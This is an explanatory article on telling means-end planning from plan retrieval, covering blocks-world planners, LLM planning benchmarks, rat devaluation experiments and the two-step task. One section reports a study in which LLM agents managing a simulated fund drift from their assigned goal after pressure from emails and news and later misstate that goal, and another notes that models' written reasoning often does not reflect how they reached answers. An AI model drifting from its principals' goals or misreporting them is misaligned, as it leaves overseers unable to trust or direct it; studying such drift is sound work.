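# How to tell means-end inference from plan retrieval by behavior

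## What is the difference between working out a plan and retrieving one?

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that will bring about a goal. An agent can get a plan by means-end inference or by plan retrieval. In means-end inference, the agent derives the plan from its goal and a representation of what the available actions require and bring about. In plan retrieval, the agent produces a plan because the situation resembles one for which it already has that plan or a template of it. For example, a cook who has never made an omelette can infer how to make one if he knows what heat does to beaten egg and what butter does to a pan, while another cook follows a recipe she memorized years ago. The omelettes may taste the same, so a diner who sees only the food cannot tell whether the cook inferred the plan or retrieved it.

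Working out a plan and retrieving one can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If there is no butter, the cook who worked out her plan can ask what the butter was for and look for a substitute. The cook with only the recipe can't continue unless she also knows a recipe without butter. Researchers who study planning through behavior look for situations like this. A mark of inference is a feature of behavior that they offer as evidence that someone inferred a plan rather than retrieved it.

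### Planning problems

Researchers in artificial intelligence define a planning problem as an initial state of the world, a goal, and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The preconditions and effects of all the actions make up the action model. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one in which the goal holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package due in London, where the plan is to load the package, drive, and unload.

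An action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), adds the set of facts add(*a*), and deletes the set of facts del(*a*). The agent can take *a* in state *s* if *s* contains every fact in pre(*a*). The new state is *s* without the facts in del(*a*) and with those in add(*a*). A sequence of actions solves the problem if the agent can take each one in order and the last state contains the goal.

The add and delete lists come from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a note on a program intended to plan a robot's movements. *STRIPS* assumes that any fact not in an action's lists stays the same. An earlier system needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, so after each step the robot took, it might have to prove again that a box across the room had not moved.

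### A three-block example

Three blocks are on a table, with C on A and B beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move one block onto another block or onto the table. Its preconditions are that the moving block has nothing on it and that the destination, if it is a block, has nothing on it either. The table always has room.

Means-ends analysis is one way to derive a plan. The planner looks for a difference between the present state and the goal, then finds an action that would remove it. If the action's preconditions do not yet hold, the planner makes them a subgoal. Anderson (1993) considered this the main form of human problem solving. John Pollock's *Goal Regression* traces the idea of working back from a goal through subgoals at least to Aristotle.

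1. A should be on B and is not. Moving A onto B would remove this difference, but A must be clear first, and C sits on it.
2. Clearing A becomes the subgoal. Moving C to the table achieves it, and nothing stands in the way of that move, because C is clear.
3. All three blocks now stand on the table. A is still not on B, and B is still not on C, so there are two moves to choose between.
4. Moving A onto B would cover B, and B must be clear before it can go onto C. Moving B onto C spoils nothing that the other move needs. So B goes onto C, and then A onto B.

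The plan is therefore: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

The difficulty is in step 4. A planner that returned to the difference it had started with would put A on B, which stops B from moving, so it would have to take A off again, put B on C and put A back, for five moves in all. The puzzle became a standard one in the 1970s because of this interaction between the two halves of the goal. Tate (1975) noted that STRIPS handled interactions by attempting a goal again after something had undone it, which often made its plans longer than necessary. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed planning for one goal and then modifying that plan to achieve the other as well. Here that means starting with the two moves that get A onto B and inserting B's move between them.

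### The same plan from memory

Now suppose a student has seen this puzzle in a textbook and remembers the answer. She says to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. She has not asked what any move is for, but her plan is identical to that of someone who worked it out, so examining the plan cannot show who remembered it and who worked it out. Its quality does not help either, because the student gives the shortest possible plan, while someone who works out a plan by taking the goals one at a time gets five moves.

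A system can retrieve a plan without having stored the exact case. Stored plans range from the answer to one problem to a procedure for a whole class of problems, and both kinds exist for the three-block puzzle.

The narrowest store is an exact lookup, which pairs this start and this goal with these three moves and fails if the blocks are relabeled. A template covers every relabeling by replacing the letters with slots: when *z* sits on *x*, *y* stands beside them, and the goal is *x* on *y* on *z*, move *z* to the table, *y* onto *z* and *x* onto *y*. The template also works from some starts it wasn't written for. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and with the goal held fixed, the same three moves succeed from three of them. From each of the other ten, at least one move is impossible or pointless. If *x* starts on *z*, the plan cannot begin, because *z* is not free to move.

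A general procedure covers all 13 and works for any number of blocks. It puts every block on the table, then builds the tower from the bottom up. Corrêa and his co-authors found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, often did this on block problems. On the three-block puzzle, the procedure again moves C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B, so its use can be detected only on other problems. For example, if B is already on C and A is beside them, one move is enough, but the procedure takes B down and puts it back before adding A.

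Whether to call this last case retrieval is partly a matter of definition. Someone who follows the procedure does not consult the action model to choose a move, and will run into trouble if the table has room for only two blocks. But she does more than recite, because she has to look at the current state and order the moves to suit it. It is best to place cases on a scale, according to how much of the plan the agent had beforehand and how much it derived from the preconditions and effects of the actions.

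A single program can also be at different points on that scale at different times. Gerald Sussman's HACKER, from the early 1970s, solved block problems by writing small programs. His thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), describes its "Answer Library", a store of procedures indexed by the kind of problem each one suits. HACKER tries the library first, and writes a new procedure only when nothing there applies. Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) follows one such run, in which HACKER has to put A on B while C sits on A. Its block-moving routine returns an error that identifies the unmet prerequisite, and HACKER writes code to clear A. Because that code is general, HACKER can retrieve it the next time a block needs clearing, instead of working it out again. Nilsson and Fikes similarly proposed that STRIPS save a solved problem as a template, a new action with parameters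 in place of the particular objects.

### Approximate retrieval and the case against it

The distinction has become contentious because of large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it and have learned to do so from an enormous quantity of human writing, including many plans. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that these models do "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, a language model doesn't return exact records as a database does. It reconstructs a probable completion word by word, so it combines pieces of different texts and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce even an answer it has seen. A plan can therefore be new, in the sense that nobody ever wrote it down, and still be a product of retrieval.

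Kambhampati distinguishes planning knowledge (actions with their preconditions and effects, the usual recipes, past cases) from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that will run, with the interactions between subgoals sorted out. He says planning requires both, but grants that language models have a good deal of the knowledge. He thinks a language model's wedding plan looks competent because nobody executes it as written and the person who uses it resolves the conflicts. The three-block puzzle is about the smallest problem in which such conflicts matter. His main evidence was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did far worse on planning problems after his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

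Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp argue that the latest models have overturned this conclusion. They gave several models freshly generated problems, checked every plan with a validation program, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of them than the strongest conventional planner in the comparison. Fresh problems rule out exact lookup, but they are weaker evidence against recall of a general procedure. The problems came from eight domains of a public planning competition, and a procedure for stacking blocks works as well on a fresh problem as on an old one. Aware of this, they also disguised the names, and those results need separate discussion.

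Kambhampati's own group had shifted its position somewhat by then. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), its study of o1, has a section headed "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". o1 was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning models", which generate a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. The group suggested that o1 adds something like deliberate thought to an underlying language model, probably through further training by reinforcement learning and a search whose extent varies with the problem. They called this a guess, since few details of the system were public.

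A model that writes out "C is on A, so move C first" may not have derived the move that way, because a system can learn to produce derivations as it learns any other behavior. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their co-authors trained models from scratch on problems with solutions and step-by-step derivations that a program could check. Models trained only on correct derivations still sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. Models trained on derivations unrelated to their problems did about as well, and better on problems unlike those in training. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati's group reviews studies of intermediate text and concludes that it often does not lead to the solution in any logically interpretable sense. Commercial models may differ from those built for experiments in this respect.

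### What a passed test is worth

A test result favors inference to the extent that an agent working by retrieval would have been unlikely to produce it. Suppose that before the test inference and retrieval seem equally likely, and that an agent that infers passes 90% of the time, since even a good planner slips. If a retriever passes 60% of the time, then after a pass

P(inference) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

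The pass has raised the probability by only ten points. If a retriever passes 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.475, or about 95%. The inferring agent is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the retriever's chance of passing.

| Inferrer passes | Retriever passes | P(inference) after a pass | P(inference) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
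| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Even odds are a convenient starting point. Someone who started with a 10% probability of inference would raise it to 67% after a pass on the test that retrievers pass 5% of the time, but only to 14% after a pass on the test they pass 60% of the time.

The three-block puzzle now belongs roughly in the top row. It has been in textbooks for decades, so any agent with a good memory and wide reading will solve it. Kambhampati makes the same point with an old interview question, why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was first asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A test can thus become less useful without changing, and this happens fastest with systems that train on a large part of everything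 in print.

The retriever's pass rate is also the hardest number in the table to estimate, because it depends on the retriever. A template fails on starting arrangements that a general procedure handles easily. The intuition that "nobody could do this from memory" is a poor substitute for a measurement. One way to measure the rate is to give the same test to a retrieval baseline, a system known to work by recall alone.

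### What a failed test is worth

Failure is harder to interpret than the third row suggests, because agents that work out their plans also fail, for reasons that have little to do with how they plan.

Limited capacity is the simplest of these. The conventional planners in the comparison by Corrêa and his co-authors are designed to derive their plans from an action model. With 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem, the best of them solved 234 out of 360. Some of the problems had hundreds of blocks, and its failure on the other 126 is no reason to think it was retrieving plans. The bottom row of the table shows that on a test this hard, a pass is still strong evidence of inference, but a failure leaves the probability of inference at about one in three.

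Lapses of attention have the same effect. A child who can work out the block puzzle may lose interest, or forget halfway through which block goes at the bottom. Misunderstanding is a harder case, because the agent may have reasoned correctly. Someone who reads "A on B on C" as an order of building, with A first, will move C to the table, B onto A and C onto B. The tower ends up upside down, but every move follows from the goal as that person understood it.

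Testing the skills that planning requires separately helps to some extent. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a set of problems with eight subtasks, including judging whether an action is possible in a given state and working out the state that follows it. If an agent gets those wrong, its failure to find a plan is little evidence about whether it can infer one, since it lacked a correct action model to infer from. If it gets them right and still cannot find the plan, the problem is in combining those judgments into a plan. Spatial puzzles show a gap of this kind even in current systems. In *MindTopo* (2026), the average score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was about 60% on recognizing relations such as enclosure and 50% on planning with them. But a plan takes more steps than a judgment about a single state, and each step is another chance for error,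 so even an agent that inferred everything would show some gap if it made occasional mistakes.

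## Does the behavior change when the goal changes?

An agent that derived its plan from a goal should change or drop the plan when the goal changes. Psychologists have tested animals on this for decades, usually with a plan of a single action, such as pressing a lever for sugar. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) give the field's two criteria in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the animal knows about the action's consequences and on how much the animal currently values them. These correspond to the action model and the goal that means-end inference needs. In the lever example, the action model contains only the fact that pressing the lever brings sugar.

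Alternatively, the animal may press out of habit, because it is in front of the lever and pressing there has been rewarded before, whether or not it still wants sugar. A habit is the simplest kind of plan retrieval, in which a cue triggers a single stored action and the animal needs no record of what the action is for.

### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the food and leaves the lever's effect alone. Butterfill, in *Lecture 16*, a handout on the philosophy of action, sets out the standard procedure:

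1. Training. The rat is in a chamber with a lever, and pressing the lever delivers sucrose, which is new to it.
2. Devaluation. In another chamber, the experimenter makes the rat ill with a mild poison and then exposes it to sucrose, which it comes to dislike.
3. Test. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

The rat has not pressed the lever since it came to dislike sucrose. If it presses less in the test, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sucrose and that sucrose is now unpleasant. The lever delivers nothing during the test because otherwise the rat would taste the unpleasant sucrose just after pressing and might press less for that reason alone, even if pressing were only a habit.

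Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, so a test that withholds the food needs a comparison group. In their 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson gave rats two foods, one for pressing the lever and one that arrived regardless of what the rats did. They then paired one food with illness, the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. All the rats had been ill and had developed an aversion to one of the foods, but those averse to the earned food pressed less in the test.

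Balleine and Dickinson later used two actions and a gentler way of lowering a food's value. As Griffiths and colleagues describe it, the rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then ate as much as they liked of one of the foods. When the rats could perform either action but neither produced food, they clearly preferred the one that had earned the other food. Because each rat chooses between its own two actions, a general loss of appetite or energy cannot explain the preference.

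The procedure also works on people, who can simply be told that something has lost its value. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, Suetani, Baker and colleagues (2022) had participants tilt a virtual vending machine left or right with a joystick to get two kinds of token. Training ended once a participant had correctly answered six questions in a row about which direction earned which token. The researchers then told participants that one token was counterfeit and worth less, and let them tilt the machine freely for ten 12-second periods without showing them what they had earned.

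A statistical grouping of the results classed 28 of 34 healthy participants as "intact" and six as "impaired". Of 43 people with persistent psychosis, 18 were intact and 25 impaired. The groups remembered equally well which direction earned which token, and all of them rated the counterfeit token lower than before. The impaired participants therefore had the knowledge and the changed preference, but used them less when choosing. Six out of 34 is a sizeable failure rate for healthy adults, who can surely see why one wouldn't work for counterfeit tokens. The rate is partly due to the grouping's cutoff, since participants who favored the valuable token about 70% of the time still counted as impaired.

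### Breaking the link between action and reward

Contingency degradation does the reverse. The food keeps its value, and the experimenter makes the action irrelevant to getting it by also delivering the food when the animal does nothing. The usual measure of how much an action matters is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

If pressing brings food 60% of the time and not pressing never does, ΔP is 0.6. If food comes 60% of the time either way, ΔP is zero and pressing makes no difference. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then gave one of the foods at the same rate whether or not the rats performed the action that earned it. The rats reduced that action more than the other.

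Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, ran a version with 27 healthy adults and 27 patients. Participants could press a space bar or leave it alone during two-minute blocks, and rewards of 25 pence appeared with one probability in the seconds when they pressed and another in the seconds when they did not. After each block they rated how far pressing had caused the rewards, from −100 (always prevented them) to 100 (always caused them). The healthy participants produced these averages in four of the blocks:

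| Chance of reward after a press | Chance of reward without one | ΔP | Seconds with a press | Causal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 62% | 56 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 38% | 22 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 29% | 10 |
| 0% | 60% | −0.6 | 20% | −55 |

In the top three rows, a press led to a reward equally often. On the simplest account of habit, people keep pressing only because reward follows a press, so they should have pressed at about the same rate in all three. But they pressed less than half as often in the third row as in the first. The remaining 29% is poor evidence of habit, because pressing had no downside and someone who had concluded that it made no difference had no particular reason to stop.

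The patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people repeat actions they know are excessive. Their causal ratings were close to the healthy group's, but they kept pressing more when ΔP was 0.3. As in the token experiment, people can know what an action does and still not act on that knowledge.

Contingency degradation, unlike devaluation, has to give the subject feedback, because the subject can only learn that its action is no longer needed for the reward by seeing rewards arrive without it. A positive result therefore shows that behavior follows the causal relation as the subject learns it. Devaluation gives cleaner evidence that the subject combined facts it already had.

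### Long training

In *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of research on how the brain selects goals, Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) report that an action repeated many times in constant conditions tends to become insensitive to the value of its outcome. The same rat could therefore pass a devaluation test in the first week and fail it in the tenth, with the same lever and the same food. The test classifies an action only at the time of testing, so a failure after long training does not show how the animal first arrived at the action. Similarly, HACKER, the block-stacking program of the 1970s, wrote a new procedure and afterwards retrieved it from its library.

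The evidence that long training produces habits is weaker in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) report in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits this way in healthy participants and failed each time. Psychologists also look for habits with the two-step task, a choice game that has its own problems.

### Do only these tests justify talk of belief and desire?

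In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 claim that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the two rationally combine to produce it. The animal must believe that the action brings about an outcome and desire that outcome. Devaluation alters the desire and contingency degradation alters the belief, so if the explanation is right, behavior should change in response to each.

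They insist on experiments because natural behavior is misleading. Evolution fits animals to their surroundings, so even behavior that involves no beliefs will look sensible in the circumstances in which it evolved. People are also quick to see purposes, even in a sunflower turning toward the light. To find out whether the individual animal is being rational, an experimenter has to put it in a situation where its actions no longer have their usual outcomes.

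An omission schedule cancels the reward whenever the animal makes a certain response. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signaled food, and that pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. On the omission schedule, each peck canceled the food, so the stimulus stopped signaling food and the pecking died out. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

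Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal on such a schedule might still believe that its response works. In another experiment, chicks that had to move away from a food bowl to reach it still got the food on about 30% of their approaches, which was perhaps often enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing rules this out, because the pigeon resumed pecking after trials on which it got food by not pecking, and those trials should have weakened any belief that pecking brings food. The contingency between pecking and food, ΔP, was as negative as it can be. The argument is convincing for this kind of pecking, although the published record is of one bird. It is little evidence about actions such as lever pressing, which respond to devaluation.

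Allen and Bekoff also made a more general objection, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that no experiment tests a belief in isolation because one can always save the hypothesis by revising some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example of how their own method can go wrong. A researcher trains hungry rats to work for sugar solution, then makes them thirsty and expects them to want the solution more. If their behavior does not change, the researcher may wrongly conclude that it was never based on desire. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats do adjust when they go from hungry to thirsty, but only if they have previously had both sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

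The rats have to learn from experience what a food is worth to them in a given state. A rat that has never drunk sugar solution while thirsty does not know that it is good for thirst, so even a perfectly goal-directed rat would go on as before. Poisoning works the same way. In a passage that Butterfill quotes, Balleine and Dickinson report that rats change their behavior only if they come into contact with the food again after the aversion training. This is why step 2 above includes exposure to sucrose. An experimenter who left it out could mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

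Errors like this are a reason for caution about negative results, but Heyes and Dickinson think too much caution is also a danger. Almost any evidence can be made to fit everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and in their view an account that no evidence could count against explains nothing. They therefore ask their opponents to say what would make them give up their account.

In *Intentionality*, Allen (1995) gives another reason for resisting a fixed test. Chemists investigated gold by its color, density and hardness before they knew about atomic structure, and a strict definition based on those properties would have prejudged what gold was. He thinks scientists should likewise begin with rough ideas about which mental states are about something, and refine them by comparing animals, people and machines. With Bekoff, he suggested that a predator's image of its prey, or a bee's map of its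 surroundings, might have content even if the behavior it causes fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell, unless the image or map can guide behavior that is rational given its content.

Part of this dispute is about a broader question than how an agent arrived at a plan. A bee could have a map in Allen's sense without using it to infer its route. But means-end inference is by definition sensitive to the goal and to what the action does, so Heyes and Dickinson's criteria fit it well. The thirsty rats show that these criteria are more reliable when an animal meets them than when it doesn't.

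### Changing a language model's goal

A researcher can change a language model's goal by writing a different instruction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as agents, giving them tools to act in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, until the fund met a condition such as having $5 billion under management. The agent then had to notice that the condition was met and return to its main goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, each a quarter of a year's trading, and the researchers ensured that the agent finished it with more than 95% of the portfolio in high-profit, high-emission stocks.

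They scored the following ten steps in two ways. Drift through action is the share of its budget the agent spends on low-emission stocks in an ordinary run, which has no profit phase, minus the share it spends on them after the switch. If the agent spends 80% in the ordinary run and 60% after the switch, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the portfolio is still in high-emission stocks at the end than in the ordinary run. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged them over 20 runs for each setting.

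Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of 240 runs, but it kept slightly too many of its old stocks in the hardest conditions, which included a profit phase of over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its purchases almost completely, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell.

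All four models drifted further from the main goal after a longer profit phase, which resembles the effect of long training on rats. The mechanism must be different, because the model itself doesn't change during the simulation. The agent's past actions are part of the text it reads before choosing the next one. To find out what in that text mattered, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly stayed low. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings, as if the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

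A separate experiment left the agent's instructions alone and pressured it through news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under a plain instruction to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 under a plain instruction to minimize emissions. A more emphatic instruction to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated drift. These results complicate any test that changes a model's goal, because the model may take a goal from an email as well as from its instructions. In rat experiments, a rat's refusal to eat sucrose confirms that the devaluation worked. The nearest equivalent here was asking the models at the end what their goal was. Those that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal.

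Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect result is modest evidence of means-end inference. The instructions explicitly told the agent to sell its high-emission stocks in the second phase, so it had to notice the switch and follow the instruction, but it didn't have to work out that selling would serve the goal. The four models also date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

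In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a closer analogue of the rat experiment, which so far exists only as a design. They would use rewards to train two identical copies of a language-model agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one copy briefly and the other at length. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training kept responding for the worthless outcome, its behavior would look like a habit. They want to compare theories of compulsive behavior in people, but the design would work equally well for studying how an agent chooses its actions.

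Schulz and Scheuber, however, doubt that behavior would settle the matter. They write that it "constrains little" because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so their design relies mainly on an intervention inside the network. Unlike a rat, a language model may also have read many accounts of how animals and people behave in devaluation experiments, and could respond as those accounts lead one to expect. The proposal therefore includes a kind of retrieval baseline, a copy of the agent that gets a written description of the training instead of the training itself. If that copy behaves in the same way, reading about the training was enough to produce the result.

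### A store indexed by goal

These tests are good at detecting retrieval in which a cue triggers an action whatever the agent wants. They are much worse at detecting retrieval from a store organized by goal. Suppose a rat has in effect two entries, "for sugar, press the lever" and "for pellets, pull the chain". After eating its fill of sugar, it wants pellets, looks up the entry for pellets and pulls the chain. It passes the devaluation test without considering what would happen if it pressed the lever.

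Mannella and colleagues propose that animals choose a goal by its current value, and that activating the goal then triggers recall of the action that leads to it. They call these links from goal to action "inverse models", in contrast to the "forward" models, from an action to its predicted outcome, that other accounts usually emphasize. If they are right, the standard example of goal-directed behavior is itself a case of retrieval, with the goal as the index. For a single action, it is hard to say what more inference would add, because knowing that pressing the lever brings sugar is nearly the same as knowing that one gets sugar by pressing the lever.

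An agent that retrieves plans can still respond correctly to a new goal if it has stored plans for that goal. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, six of which are complete towers. A store with an entry for every starting arrangement and every tower would need 78 entries, six of them empty because the tower is already there. An agent with that store would respond correctly to any change from one tower to another. A person who knew the solutions only for a tower with A on top would fail when asked for one with C on top.

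An agent acting from habit will seldom pass a test that changes the goal, so a pass is strong evidence against habit. But an agent that retrieves stored plans may pass as often as one that infers if it has plans for both the old goal and the new one, and then a pass is no evidence against retrieval.

This applies to the investment test as well. Profit and low emissions are both familiar goals, and much has been written about how to invest for either, so a model could switch from one ready-made strategy to another. A more demanding test would switch to a goal that probably has no ready-made strategy, such as keeping the portfolio's total emissions as close as possible to a randomly chosen figure. Buying the cleanest or the most profitable companies would then be wrong, and the agent would have to use what it knows about each company's emissions to work out which combination of purchases comes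 closest.

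## Can learned habits pass a test meant to detect planning?

In outcome devaluation, a researcher changes what an animal wants once and then runs one short test. The two-step task makes a similar change on every trial, so a few hundred trials give a detailed record of how someone chooses. Psychologists use this task to separate two ways of learning from reward, model-free and model-based.

A model-free learner estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. After every attempt it moves the estimate toward the result, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't record what an action leads to. A model-based learner does, and it works out an action's value from where the action leads and the reward available there. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of a driver at an intersection. A model-free driver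 has learned that turning left here is good, while a model-based driver has learned that turning left leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to work. If Cedar Street closes, the model-based driver can reconsider at once, but the model-free driver keeps turning left until enough bad trips have lowered the estimate.

Model-based choice is a form of means-end inference. Model-free choice is retrieval, though the learner retrieves a stored value rather than a plan. Psychologists commonly equate model-free choice with habit, but some dispute this.

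### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the task, which Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) describe in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* On each trial a participant chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own probability of reward, which drifts between 25% and 75% over the session.

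Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on yellow by a rare transition, and gets a reward. For simplicity, assume that each screen has one option and every estimate starts at 0.5. A reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, and a learner moves an estimate halfway toward each result.

The model-free learner updates only its estimate for the choice it made. Its estimate for left rises to 0.75 and its estimate for right stays at 0.5, so it favors left.

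The model-based learner credits the yellow screen, whose value rises to 0.75 while green stays at 0.5. It then works out the value of each side:

- left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It favors right, because right is the usual way to yellow.

Neither learner always takes the higher value. In a common choice rule, the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + exp(−*T*(left − right))), where a larger *T* makes choices less random. With *T* = 5, the two learners would repeat a choice of left this often:

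| Last trial | Model-free learner repeats | Model-based learner repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a common transition | 78% | 62% |
| Reward after a rare transition | 78% | 38% |
| No reward after a common transition | 22% | 38% |
| No reward after a rare transition | 22% | 62% |

The model-free learner responds only to the reward. The model-based learner is more likely to repeat its choice if the reward followed a common transition, and less likely if it followed a rare one. Researchers treat this interaction between transition and outcome as the sign of planning. People usually show both patterns, and the standard interpretation is that they plan some of the time.

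### Planning brings no extra reward

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free and a model-based learner on the original task, after tuning each to get as much reward as it could. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the model-based learner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a program that chose at random between left and right and learned only at the colored screens. A program that chooses at random throughout is rewarded on 50% of trials. Kool and colleagues varied how fast the simulated learners learned and how randomly they chose, and found no settings at which more planning brought more reward.

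The task's outcomes depend heavily on chance, because the "rare" transitions happen often and the best available option is seldom much better than the others. People who have had the task explained to them tend to plan anyway, but animals are less patient and often settle for always choosing the same side or alternating.

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version in which planning earns more reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each screen has one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based learner now earned 0.649 rewards per trial and the model-free learner 0.594. A participant who always knew which screen was better would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the model-based learner came close to the maximum. But the change also made the standard analysis unreliable.

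### A false sign of planning

In the reduced task the model-free learner showed the interaction between transition and outcome, although the program made no use of transitions.

Suppose green is the screen that pays out 80% of the time, so left is the better choice. The sign of planning is a tendency to repeat a choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The chance of getting one of these two results is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80 after choosing left and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20 after choosing right, so they mostly follow good choices. A model-free learner that has just made the good choice usually had a clear preference for it before the trial, and a clear preference tends to survive one more result. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after these results, as a planner would.

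Researchers usually analyze the task with a regression that predicts whether the participant repeats a choice. Akam and colleagues confirmed an earlier proposal for correcting this analysis by adding a term for whether the choice was the better one, which the experimenter knows from having set the probabilities. With this term, the model-free learner no longer showed a false sign of planning. The model-based learner still showed the sign, although it was about a third smaller. When the probabilities drifted instead of swapping, a yes-or-no term removed only some of the false sign, and a term for how much better the choice was removed the rest. The added term correlates with the sign of planning, so the analysis may need more data. In the original task, the false sign is so small that Akam and colleagues see no reason to doubt the analyses of human data on that account.

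### Fixed rules that look like planning

The correction doesn't help against a learner that has noticed a regularity in the task. A reward at green suggests that green is currently the better screen, and left usually leads there. The learner can turn this into a rule to go left after a reward at green or no reward at yellow, and right after a reward at yellow or no reward at green.

Akam and colleagues call a program that learns this rule the "reward-as-cue" agent. It uses ordinary model-free learning, but keeps separate estimates for left and right after each of the four possible endings of the previous trial. Once it has learned these estimates, it needs no model and makes no predictions. In the example above, where left led to yellow and a reward, it goes right, as the planner does. It favors the same side as the planner in every row of the table.

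The rule also performs well. In the reduced task, whichever side the participant chose, the last result points to the better side 80% of the time. Between swaps, the rule is therefore rewarded on 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 61%, of trials. In the simulations, the reward-as-cue agent earned more than the model-free learners, so an animal would have a reason to acquire the rule. The agent can still be distinguished from a planner because its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas the influence of past trials on a planner fades gradually.

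The "latent-state" agent doesn't have this weakness. It assumes that either green or yellow is the good screen, and it updates the probability of each after every trial. If it starts undecided, one reward at yellow raises the probability that yellow is good to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, less a small allowance for the chance that the good screen has changed. It then follows a fixed rule of going left if green is probably good and right if yellow is. Its choices show the interaction, the influence of past trials on them fades as it does for a planner, and it earned about as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. They used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a person typically does about 200.

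The latent-state agent infers which screen is good, but it retrieves the action. The program doesn't represent left as leading to green, so the agent isn't doing means-end inference. Akam and colleagues grant that its two hidden states amount to a kind of world model, and they suggest treating model-free and model-based learning as the ends of a spectrum.

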